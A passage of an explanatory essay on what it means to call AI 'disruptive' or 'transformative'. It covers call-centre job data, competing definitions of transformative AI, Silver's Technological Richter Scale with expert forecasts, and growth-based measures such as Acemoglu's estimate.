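Call centres are an obvious place to look for displacement by AI, since much of the work is answering customers' questions. In October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

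This is good evidence that call-centre work is shrinking worldwide, but the evidence that AI is responsible is weaker. Revelio says that the decline began in high-income countries and "coincided with" the rise of AI chatbots, which is a claim about timing. More usefully, it reports that call-centre employment in middle-income countries used to move together with other office and administrative work, but after the launch of ChatGPT, call centres stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office hiring is therefore an unlikely explanation. Moving the work to cheaper countries can't explain the worldwide decline either, because it would have moved jobs without reducing the total. But anything else that affected call centres in particular, such as better self-service websites, could have produced the same pattern.

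However, employment seems to be growing in the Philippines, one of the world's main centres for this work. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) cites figures from the country's industry association showing that the sector employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024. The association expects 1.73 million in 2026, and its president said this growth "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement". South Africa's outsourcing industry also added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, according to *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

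These numbers don't contradict Revelio's, because employment can rise in two countries while it falls worldwide. The Philippine figure also counts people who do accounting, human resources and other office work for foreign companies, so it could rise even if call centres employed fewer people. Still, it is strong evidence against the prediction that AI would have wiped out the Philippine industry by now.

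AI may have displaced some workers even though the sector's workforce is growing. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), notes that firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, a company could handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer people, or keep everyone if lower costs brought in 15% more work. Ayeng reports that the sector's revenue grew by about 7% in 2025 while its workforce grew by about 4%. Rising productivity could explain the difference, but so could higher prices or a shift to better-paid services.

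AI may even be creating some of the Philippine jobs. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when technology reduces language barriers. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If AI makes it easier for an American company to use staff in Manila, it could displace workers in Ohio while adding to Philippine employment.

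Evidence from employers is also mixed. DMG Consulting's *Will AI help or hurt contact center BPOs* reports a December 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which only 20% of customer-service leaders had reduced staff because of AI. DMG adds that some companies are quietly rehiring. Yet 20% could be enough to explain Revelio's figure. If a fifth of equally large companies each cut a quarter of their staff and the rest stayed the same, total employment would fall by 5%. AI wouldn't necessarily be the cause of a slowdown in the Philippines. Punongbayan points out that proposals in the United States to keep call-centre work at home could also discourage clients from expanding abroad.

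Even if AI caused the whole 5.3% fall, whether that counts as disruption would depend on the sense of the word. It fits Christensen's theory only in part. Chatbots may well start with the simplest questions and work upwards, as the theory describes, but the established call-centre companies are not ignoring them. Revelio Labs reports that TP, a global operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting. If that works, TP may keep its customers and lose only some of its workers. Christensen's theory doesn't cover those job losses, because it is about competition between companies.

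For those workers, "disruption" in the everyday sense may be accurate. Of the people in middle-income countries who leave call centres for other jobs, half go into other customer-service, sales or office work, usually for less pay, and only 10.8% move into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Call centres have also been a common route into office work for women and young people in poorer countries, so their decline could weaken a social institution as well as an industry. That social effect is closer to Hopster's concern, though employment figures alone can't show whether norms or concepts have changed.

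Punongbayan cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in overall employment or unemployment in the United States. A 5.3% fall in one line of work is compatible with that finding. To measure how much of the fall AI caused, researchers would need to compare call centres that adopted it early with similar ones that adopted it late, and count how many customers' problems each resolved without a person.

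## Transformative: how broad, how extreme, how hard to reverse

People who call AI "transformative", and not merely disruptive, are making a claim about its total effect, but they use the word for effects of at least two sizes. Some mean a change like the one electricity brought, while others mean a far larger one, like the industrial revolution.

The phrase "transformative AI" originally had the larger meaning. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky was helping a philanthropic funder plan its work on risks from AI. He thought a good way to judge a possible development was to ask whether it could compare with the most significant events in history. He expected the answer to be no for most causes, but argued in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) that it could be yes for AI. He defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that sets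 off a "transition" at least comparable to the industrial revolution or the much earlier agricultural one.

He wanted a looser term than AGI or superintelligence. An AI that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments would lack many human abilities, but it would still count as transformative if it sped up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did.

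Karnofsky admitted that his rough definition left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and for roughly what a person would cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
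- It is an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The description about jobs concerns capability, so an AI could fit it without causing a transition if regulators and customers kept it out of every workplace. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

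### Six lines that bend after 1800

The funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), later reported that most people who came across the rough definition misunderstood it, though this was its staff's impression and not a survey result. The staff plausibly attributed the confusion to the fact that many people were already talking about a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds like the same thing but usually means something much smaller. People who use that phrase count electricity as part of the second industrial revolution and computers as part of the third.

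To show how large a change it had in mind, Open Philanthropy published Muehlhauser's chart of six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. Muehlhauser explains the chart in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* The measures are life expectancy, GDP per person, the share of people who escape extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity to stand for technology in general, because a society that can send bombs across the world in hours can do the same with food and medicine.

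All six lines run almost flat from 1000 BCE and turn sharply upwards soon after 1800. Global life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years before then, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. World GDP per person, in 1990 dollars, had stayed between about $90 and $200 since ancient times. It reached $300 by 1850 and $6,539 by 2000. No other event on the chart had a comparable effect on the lines, not even the Black Death, which killed nearly a tenth of humanity by Muehlhauser's estimate. The Second World War appears as a small kink in the line for world population.

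Many wonderful things would fall short of Open Philanthropy's standard for transformative AI. Muehlhauser's example is a universal cure for cancer, which would add only 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less in the rest of the world. A prediction that AI will cure cancer is therefore not, by itself, a prediction of transformative AI.

The data behind the flat stretches are thin. For early life expectancy and poverty, Muehlhauser drew slowly rising lines to represent what historians believe, and the figures for energy and war cover only the leading societies of East and West. He found no long-run data on happiness or social ties. He also assumes that the industrial revolution caused the bends, an assumption he calls "quite plausibly wrong". These problems don't much affect the chart's main purpose, since the jump after 1800 would disappear only if the early figures were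 very far off.

Researchers still disagree about whether the English were better off by 1850, because health had not kept up with incomes, according to a London School of Economics article (LSE 2022). A transformation can be decades old before most people living through it have gained much, so the chart doesn't show what people noticed at the time.

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the total rise in GDP per person or to the change in the rate of progress. GDP per person grew by only about 2% a year from 1850 to 2000, and the total rise was enormous because that growth continued for 150 years. If growth stayed at that rate, the world would see another increase of the same size by the late 2100s without a new revolution. So the comparison must be with the change in the rate of progress, and Karnofsky's word "transition" suggests that he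 meant this.

Open Philanthropy added in a footnote that the change in growth need not be visible soon. Much of the industrial revolution's effect may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, long before it happened, and AI might similarly determine the future within a few decades. The historical point is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because flat growth figures in 2040 would not count against it.

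### Three levels of transformation

By 2019, writers were using "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), the first version of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper, reports that some meant changes like those from electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others meant something more drastic. Other definitions made no such comparison. Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, had written of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying how much change is radical. Michael Horowitz, who studies AI and international politics, meant AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which is a very wide range.

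Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that all technological transformations involve practically irreversible change. A change is irreversible if its effects last, undoing it is impossible or extremely difficult, and it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. They say "practically" because nobody can prove that a change could never be undone, so a change qualifies if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it.

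This condition excludes some serious harms. In a footnote, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems, reasoning that humanity's progress against such bias over the past century shows it can be reversed to a significant degree. A person may think biased hiring software is the most important thing about AI today and still agree that it isn't transformative in this sense.

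Transformations differ in breadth (how many aspects of life and society they affect) and extremity (how large the change is for its time). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone combine the two into three levels.

| Level | The change is practically irreversible and… | Historical analogue | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | falls mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, swarms of armed drones |
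| Transformative | affects most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by talking to them, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | is also extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together replace most current jobs or automate much of science |

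The levels are useful, but "transformative AI" now has two meanings. Karnofsky used the term for roughly what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *radically* transformative AI, while they use it for changes on the scale of electricity. Readers who see the term without a qualifier have to find out which definition the writer is using.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that a change the size of electricity could be recognized by a rise in productivity across the whole economy. Such a rise may have begun. Syverson, in a paper for the American research group EIG (2026), discusses an increase in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. He is unsure how much of it is due to AI, because it began while investment in AI was still small and at about the time the pandemic led many people to change jobs or start businesses. But he thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster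 growth lasts. If it lasted twenty years, the economy would produce about 15% more for the same work than it would have at the old rate. That gain would be worth a great deal of money but would be hard to see on Muehlhauser's chart.

### Electricity, the keyboard and the bomb

Electricity fits its place in the table well. Modern societies depend on it so heavily that, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, trying to eliminate it would very likely kill huge numbers of people by disrupting health care and trade. It reached almost every part of life, but no one can identify a separate change in the trend of the long-run figures that electricity caused.

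The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 for typewriters, is a harder case. Many people now consider its layout inferior. Anyone can switch to another layout in a minute, but society can't easily do so because hundreds of millions of people have learned QWERTY and manufacturers build for them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it as an example of lock-in, in which a technology spreads so widely that changing course becomes extremely difficult. If lock-in is enough for practical irreversibility, QWERTY is narrowly transformative because it has permanently changed one domain, typing.

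The lowest level has no minimum size, so even the extinction of an obscure species of snail qualifies, since nobody can reverse it and nothing can exactly replace the snail. One could exclude the keyboard layout on a technicality, because the definition of irreversible change requires that there be no functional equivalents, and other layouts are equivalents. Elsewhere in the paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe narrow transformations as having "an extreme impact on a narrow yet important part" of life. Including those words in the definition would have excluded both the keyboard and the snail.

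Nuclear weapons pass that stricter test. Governments could dismantle every warhead and still not return to the world of 1940, because people would know how to build more. Nuclear weapons affected few domains, so they belong on the lowest level. But they changed relations between great powers more than electricity did, and a large nuclear war could change nearly everything else. Reading the levels as a ranking of importance would wrongly place nuclear weapons below the electric motor.

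The three levels form a single scale only if changes become broader and more extreme together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge in another footnote that this is often but not always so, and that they chose, "for pragmatic reasons", examples in which it is. For AI, the exceptions may be the cases people most want to discuss. A government might use AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow while changing little about how its citizens cook, travel or work. It would be clearer to call that change narrow, extreme and irreversible than to assign it one of the three levels.

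Breadth also depends on when one measures it. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) notes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were at first confined to a few sectors and regions, while AI is spreading through virtually all industries and countries from the start. Someone who judged steam power by its breadth in 1780 would have badly underrated it. It is just as easy to overrate AI because of its early breadth, since a technology can spread widely without changing society very much. Nearly every office in the world uses spreadsheets, for example, but they have had far less effect than agriculture did.

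### Heron's engine and the credit for the industrial revolution

People have replaced the steam engine in trains, ships and most factories, but nobody has undone the social changes it helped to start. So the change in society has to be irreversible, though the technology itself can become obsolete. The steam engine also raises two harder problems for the definitions.

Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in Roman times, but little came of it, presumably because other conditions were missing, as Muehlhauser says. Yet each of the three levels covers any technology with the *potential* for a change of that kind, and steam power had that potential. Read literally, the definition makes Heron's engine at least transformative, seventeen centuries before it transformed anything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have a good reason to include "potential", because nobody can know a technology's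 effects in advance. Without that word, people could apply the term only to the past.

Almost anyone can claim that almost anything has potential. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society*, a report by NESC, the council that advises the Irish government on economic and social policy, says Ireland has the foundations to benefit from "AI's transformative potential", and soon afterwards calls AI's ultimate trajectory highly uncertain. Both statements may be true, but no future outcome would make the one about potential false. Karnofsky made a more informative claim in 2016, when he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Nothing that happens by 2036 can prove that estimate wrong, but people who would have said 1% or 60% know that they disagree with him.

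The other problem is that no single technology made the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are inconsistent about this. In one passage they say that scholars disagree about how much the steam engine contributed and that there is no clear evidence of any technology causing so large a change alone. In another they say that steam power drove the revolution, at least at first. In a 2023 essay, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang stress how much else was involved. They cite the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, who credits Europe's escape from slow growth partly to luck, including a stockpile of coal and convenient geography, and other historians who emphasize social hierarchies, mobility and empires.

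It is unfair to rank electricity below the industrial revolution, because that compares a part with the whole that contains it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "industrial revolution" for the whole change to self-sustaining growth, including the growth that followed. That includes the twentieth century, when factories and homes ran on electricity and GDP per person rose almost tenfold, according to the figures behind Muehlhauser's chart. Any single invention would rank below the industrial revolution under this definition, and AI might too.

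Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone answer that AI is more a method that produces a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robot learning, than a single technology. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also requires deciding which inventions to credit to AI. If an AI system designs a better battery and engineers spend twenty years building factories for it, some people will call the result an AI revolution and others an energy revolution. Karnofsky's rough definition requires only that AI precipitate the transition. His detailed one describes AI as the most significant driver, which historians could dispute for decades.

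### Transformative in the way the internet was

Ramani and Wang write that AI "can be 'transformative' in the same way the internet was", by raising productivity and changing habits. In the same essay, they define transformative AI by its observed economic impact and collect reasons why it will be hard to achieve. These positions are consistent because they use the word in two senses, and the quotation marks around the first "transformative" suggest that Ramani and Wang know this. But they could be listed as either believers or sceptics, depending on which part of the essay is quoted.

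They doubt that AI will make growth accelerate, mainly because of bottlenecks. They imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings, in which AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't help with construction. Suppose people want one building for every essay, and each took an hour before AI. A pair now takes just over one hour instead of two, so the economy roughly doubles in size, but speeding up writing further would add almost nothing. They argue that invention has similar bottlenecks, because even if an AI can summarize papers instantly, somebody still has to move fluids between test tubes.

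Some of Ramani and Wang's evidence is out of date. In 2023 they cited an estimate that the next tenfold increase in computing power would need hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware, which its source called impractical. CFG later reported that four technology companies were on course to spend more than $250 billion in 2025, mostly on infrastructure for AI. But the argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on that estimate, and a critic would still need to answer it. Examples of AI changing how people shop, study and write code wouldn't do so, because Ramani and Wang already accept those changes.

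Other writers combine the two sizes without noticing. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) equates its "Transformation" lens with the industrial revolution. It then describes AI as a general-purpose technology that automates tasks rather than entire jobs, creates new sectors and makes digital literacy essential. Most of that also describes the personal computer.

The difference matters to a finance ministry. If AI resembles the internet, a government can probably manage with retraining and some help for the towns that lose employers. If AI takes over work that now earns half the world's wages, retraining may not be enough, and the government may need a new way to get income to people who no longer earn it. Telling the ministry that experts expect "transformative AI" doesn't help it choose between these plans. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary,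 warns that the terms people choose also affect how they write legislation.

### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

Recent official and research texts use "transformative" in different senses. CFG, writing for policymakers in the European Union, found definitions ranging from the reorganization of industries to a new industrial revolution. It chose Dafoe's "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" because it wanted a broad sense, but this leaves open what counts as radical. The British government's science office, GO-Science, calls one of the five scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* "Transformation Economy" and another "Take-Off". Judging by the names, a British official could call AI transformative and mean something short of the most dramatic scenario.

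The term "transformative AI" originally described an effect. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, an entry in an online reference work for AI safety researchers, says that this separates it from "AGI" and "superintelligence", which refer to what an AI can do. Economists have defined it more exactly. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, also defines it by its effect, as AI that raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports.

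The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, took the other approach when they organized a conference in September 2025. They asked contributors to assume something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", according to their introduction to the resulting volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and means millions of AI systems that equal or surpass the world's best minds in almost every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster than any human.

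This was sensible for a conference, because a definition based on effects would have settled in advance the question the economists were meant to study. One contributor, Ben Jones, concluded that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulation and adoption of the results would still take time. If those delays were long enough, the AI the contributors imagined would not be transformative by the research agenda's definition.

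Some authors treat the two approaches as equivalent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines the term as AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, then quotes Karnofsky's definition as if it were the same. Karnofsky had chosen the term partly to avoid any such requirement. AI that doubled the speed of science for a century but could not repair a roof might well meet his definition, but it would not meet the paper's. Open Philanthropy, the funder that made the term known, has moved in the same direction as the paper. A page it published in 2024 explains transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence.

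A paper with "transformative" in its title may also cover scenarios that it doesn't describe as transformative. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three futures up to 2030 and describes only the extreme one as having "transformative effects". In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations is unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, and unemployment rises by a tenth of a point. A newspaper could describe only the modest scenario and still truthfully report that economists have modelled "transformative AI".

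## Measuring the size of the change

"Transformative" can describe anything from a modest rise in growth to the end of most jobs, so people sometimes give a number to be clear. Some use the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies on ten levels by their effect on society. The American statistician Nate Silver proposed it in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. Economists and many AI researchers use the economy's growth rate.

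### Silver's ten levels

As on the Richter scale for earthquakes, each level on Silver's scale stands for ten times the effect of the level below, and higher levels are rarer. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 5 is a product that matters only in its own category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos. Arguments about AI concern levels 6 to 10, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from Silver's book in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

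| Level | What Silver means by it | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year, which disrupts its field and has some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the microwave oven, the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7), the blockchain |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, which disrupts the whole of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
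| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time, which changed the course of history for good | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking the dominant position that humans now hold |

Mowshowitz likes the scale but disputes several placements. He thinks it absurd to put the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, on a level with credit cards. He ran a poll comparing it with various level-6 inventions, and it lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. He also cites an estimate from the AI model Claude that the microwave oven has saved people about $4.5 trillion worth of time, while all cryptocurrencies together had a market value of about $2 trillion. These figures measure different things, since the time saved is a past benefit and the market value depends on what buyers expect. He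 thinks Silver underrates credit cards, which might be an 8 if debit cards count too. In another poll, electricity beat both the internet and the car, though Silver puts all three at the same level.

Such polls suggest that people can often agree on which of two inventions mattered more. They don't show how much more it mattered, which a scale with tenfold steps is supposed to measure.

Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity, though he admits that they have little obvious effect on daily life in a country under a superpower's protection. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who judge technologies partly by how many areas of life they change, put nuclear weapons on the lowest of their three levels. Silver also seems inconsistent in his own ranking, since he judges the wheel by its actual effects but nuclear weapons by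 their potential.

The scale is still a good way to find out what people disagree about. Mowshowitz says that if AI stalls soon, it will be "only internet big", or level 8. He thought AI was already certain to reach that level when the best models were about as good as GPT-4, because people had barely begun to use them. He expects any substantial progress beyond the next generation to take AI to level 9 and almost certainly to 10. He thinks many people who assure him that AI will turn out fine are really predicting that it will stay at level 8, and he would like them to say so. Their disagreement with him is about the size of the change, whereas someone who expects a safe level 10 disagrees with him about the danger.

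### What a panel of experts answered

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked a large group of people to forecast using this scale. It regularly surveys 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organizations, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In the summer of 2025 it asked them how likely AI was to reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts gave a 32% chance to level 9 or above, compared with 22% among the public. The experts gave a 16% chance to level 6 or below.

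The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Chance that AI reaches this level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

On average, the experts thought AI was about twice as likely to match or exceed electricity as to fall short of it. They still saw a 30% chance that it would rank no higher than credit cards and social media.

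A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Another 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so the small average rise came from larger changes that mostly cancelled out.

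The share of these experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome also grew, from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters most often favoured level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. The probability the experts gave to level 9 or above rose only from 32% to 35%, though the two groups of experts behind those figures were not identical. It looks as if more people came to think that AI would be as big as electricity, but not many more concluded that it would be as big as agriculture.

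The panel may have been slow to see how fast AI was improving. The institute also asked about a test run by the research organization METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. But an expert who misjudged how fast AI's capabilities would improve could still be right that institutions will take decades to change. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a separate fault in how the institute reported a question about the pace of progress, but that fault doesn't affect the answers about levels.

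Silver seems to expect more than the panel does. In ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he gives a 25% chance that AI "blows our socks off" fairly soon and another 25% that it does so over one to three decades. In the other half of cases, he expects it to matter more than the internet or the car, but not to fundamentally change how people deal with one another. He didn't mention his scale in that answer, but the internet and the car are both at level 8 on it, so even his less dramatic outcome would be a high 8 or more.

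Mowshowitz would also object to the panel's view that AI is more than twice as likely to stop at level 9 by 2040 as to reach level 10. He finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 and staying there, because he expects AI that powerful to be able to help build something smarter than people. An expert on the panel could reply that AI might reorganize the world's work as thoroughly as steam did while people stay in charge, or that 2040 is too early for the last step. Asking only whether AI will be a "big deal" would not have revealed these disagreements.

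### Ten times as much of what?

Two people can predict the same average level but expect very different effects, because each level on the scale represents ten times the effect of the one below. Suppose Paul is certain that AI will reach level 8, while Mira thinks it equally likely to reach 7 or 9. Both have a mean level of 8. If level 7 has an effect of 1 unit, then level 8 has 10 and level 9 has 100. Paul expects an effect of 10 units. Mira expects the average of 1 and 100, which is 50.5 units, or about level 8.7. She expects roughly five times as large an effect as he does.

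The same calculation changes the panel's result. If level 8 counts as 1 unit, the experts' 35% chance of level 8 contributes 0.35, their 24% chance of level 9 contributes 2.4, and their 11% chance of level 10 contributes 11. The lower levels add almost nothing. The total is nearly 14 units, or about level 9.1, which is a full level above the experts' mean. Four-fifths of the total comes from the 11% chance of level 10.

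The 9.1 figure assumes that each level has ten times the effect of the one below, so it isn't a reliable measure of what experts expect. The question described the scale to panelists as "roughly logarithmic" and didn't give a factor. If each level had only twice the effect of the one below, the same answers would give about 8.5. Many panelists probably ignored the arithmetic and picked the examples that seemed closest.

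Even the comparison with earthquakes is loose. A magnitude 7 earthquake moves the ground ten times as far as a magnitude 6 and releases about 32 times as much energy. Silver writes that it is ten times more powerful, which fits the movement but not the energy. Seismologists can measure both and say which they mean, but nobody has named the quantity that increases tenfold from the video recorder to social media.

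Money is an obvious measure. If a level-8 technology permanently raised the world's income by 10%, a level-7 technology would raise it by 1%, a level-9 technology would double it, and a level-10 technology would multiply it by eleven. According to the figures behind Muehlhauser's chart, income per person has risen more than thirtyfold since before the industrial revolution. The industrial revolution would then score about 10.5, above the top of the scale, although it is an example of level 9 in the panel's question. Nuclear weapons would get no sensible score. Lives saved or lost would be a better measure for them, but social media would score very low on it.

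Rarity is another possible measure, since Silver speaks of technologies of the year, the decade and the century. It needs no unit, but the pace of invention has changed so much that the best invention of an average century before 1500 may have mattered less than the best of a single decade in the twentieth century. Defining a technology's level by its rarity also makes it impossible to discover how size and frequency are related. Scientists could discover this for earthquakes because they measured strength and frequency separately.

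The panel's question also refers to AI's "net impact", which could mean the total size of the change or the benefits minus the harms. Under the second reading, an AI that cured most diseases but caused a war that did as much harm as the cures did good would have a net impact close to zero.

Murphy and colleagues told panelists that they would never settle who was right, because the question is "inherently subjective". Two panelists who foresee the same 2040 could choose different levels, as Mira and Paul did with "big deal". The scale is still useful for starting a conversation and, because the same people answered twice, for tracking how their opinions change.

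### Growth rates and doubling times

Economic growth has a unit, and governments already publish the figures. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worked at Open Philanthropy, used growth to make the industrial revolution comparison in Karnofsky's definition more exact. She thinks of transformative AI as software that would cause "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy" (quoted in Kokotajlo, 2020, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*), assuming people use it wherever that would be profitable. Her definition is therefore about what AI could do to growth, so the software would still qualify if every government banned it and growth stayed the same.

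Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, set a simpler threshold in a 2021 report. He called growth explosive if the world economy grew by at least 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate of roughly 3%. Because the threshold concerns growth that actually happens, a ban on AI could prevent it from being met.

Doubling times make these rates easier to picture. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of one plus the growth rate. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, so a person might see it happen twice in a lifetime. At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years. After a decade, the first economy would be 22% larger, and the second would be almost fourteen times its original size.

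The comparison with the industrial revolution is ambiguous in another way. Growth in income per person rose from almost nothing to about 2% a year. If we describe this as *adding* two percentage points to growth, a comparable change now would raise world growth from 3% to 5%, and output would double every 14 years. If we describe it as *multiplying* growth by ten or more, a comparable change would raise world growth to at least 30%. Cotra's definition is based on multiplication. People who expect 5% and people who expect 30% could both honestly say that they foresee another industrial revolution.

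Some writers argue from the shape of the growth curve that economic growth is due to accelerate sharply. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* shows world output over two thousand years and points out that the growth rate has risen over time. A reader replied that the curve since 1950 is straight on a logarithmic scale, which means growth has been steady. Both descriptions are correct, but they cover different periods. The researcher David Roodman fitted a model to the long record, and its median projection has world output becoming infinite around 2047, which nobody takes literally. Kokotajlo thinks such projections get the causes backwards. He says using past growth to predict AI is like using past temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

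### Acemoglu's small number

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 he concluded that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Over ten years the gain comes to about 0.7%.

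Acemoglu reached this number by treating the economy as a list of tasks. He estimated what share of them AI could help with, narrowed that to the share where using AI would be worthwhile within ten years, and multiplied the result by the average cost saving. For example, using round numbers close to his, if AI is worth using for 5% of the economy's tasks, by value, and makes them 14% cheaper, the whole economy gains 5% of 14%, or 0.7%. A firm can be right that AI has made its programmers twice as fast, but their work is only a small part of the economy's tasks.

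The method is sound for small changes, and it makes the assumptions easy to see and challenge. Many critics dispute the inputs. Acemoglu judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were low in value, could not yet be automated reliably, or both. That was a judgement about the models of 2024, and AI now does much longer and harder tasks. Karger and colleagues cite Aghion and Bunel, who started from estimates of what GPT-4 could do and got gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's estimate. The difference depends on how many firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably hand over to it. Filippucci and colleagues got 0.25 to 0.6 points with a model that allows for industries AI barely affects. Arnon, using the Wharton Budget Model, also got a low estimate, projecting that AI would raise American productivity and output by 1.5% by 2035.

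A deeper objection is that a list of existing tasks leaves out things nobody does yet. Someone in 1890 who estimated the value of electricity from savings on lamp oil would have missed the refrigerator. If AI also speeds up research, each year's discoveries make the next year's easier, and a fixed list of tasks can't capture that. Aghion and Bunel partly accept this objection, since they expect AI's gains to be temporary unless it also automates the production of ideas.

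Still, adding even their highest figure to 2% growth gives only 3.3%, and an economy growing at that rate takes 21 years to double. Acemoglu and these critics disagree about whether AI will barely show up in the statistics or be about as important as earlier general-purpose technologies, and none of them describes explosive growth.

### Why growth might explode, and why it might not

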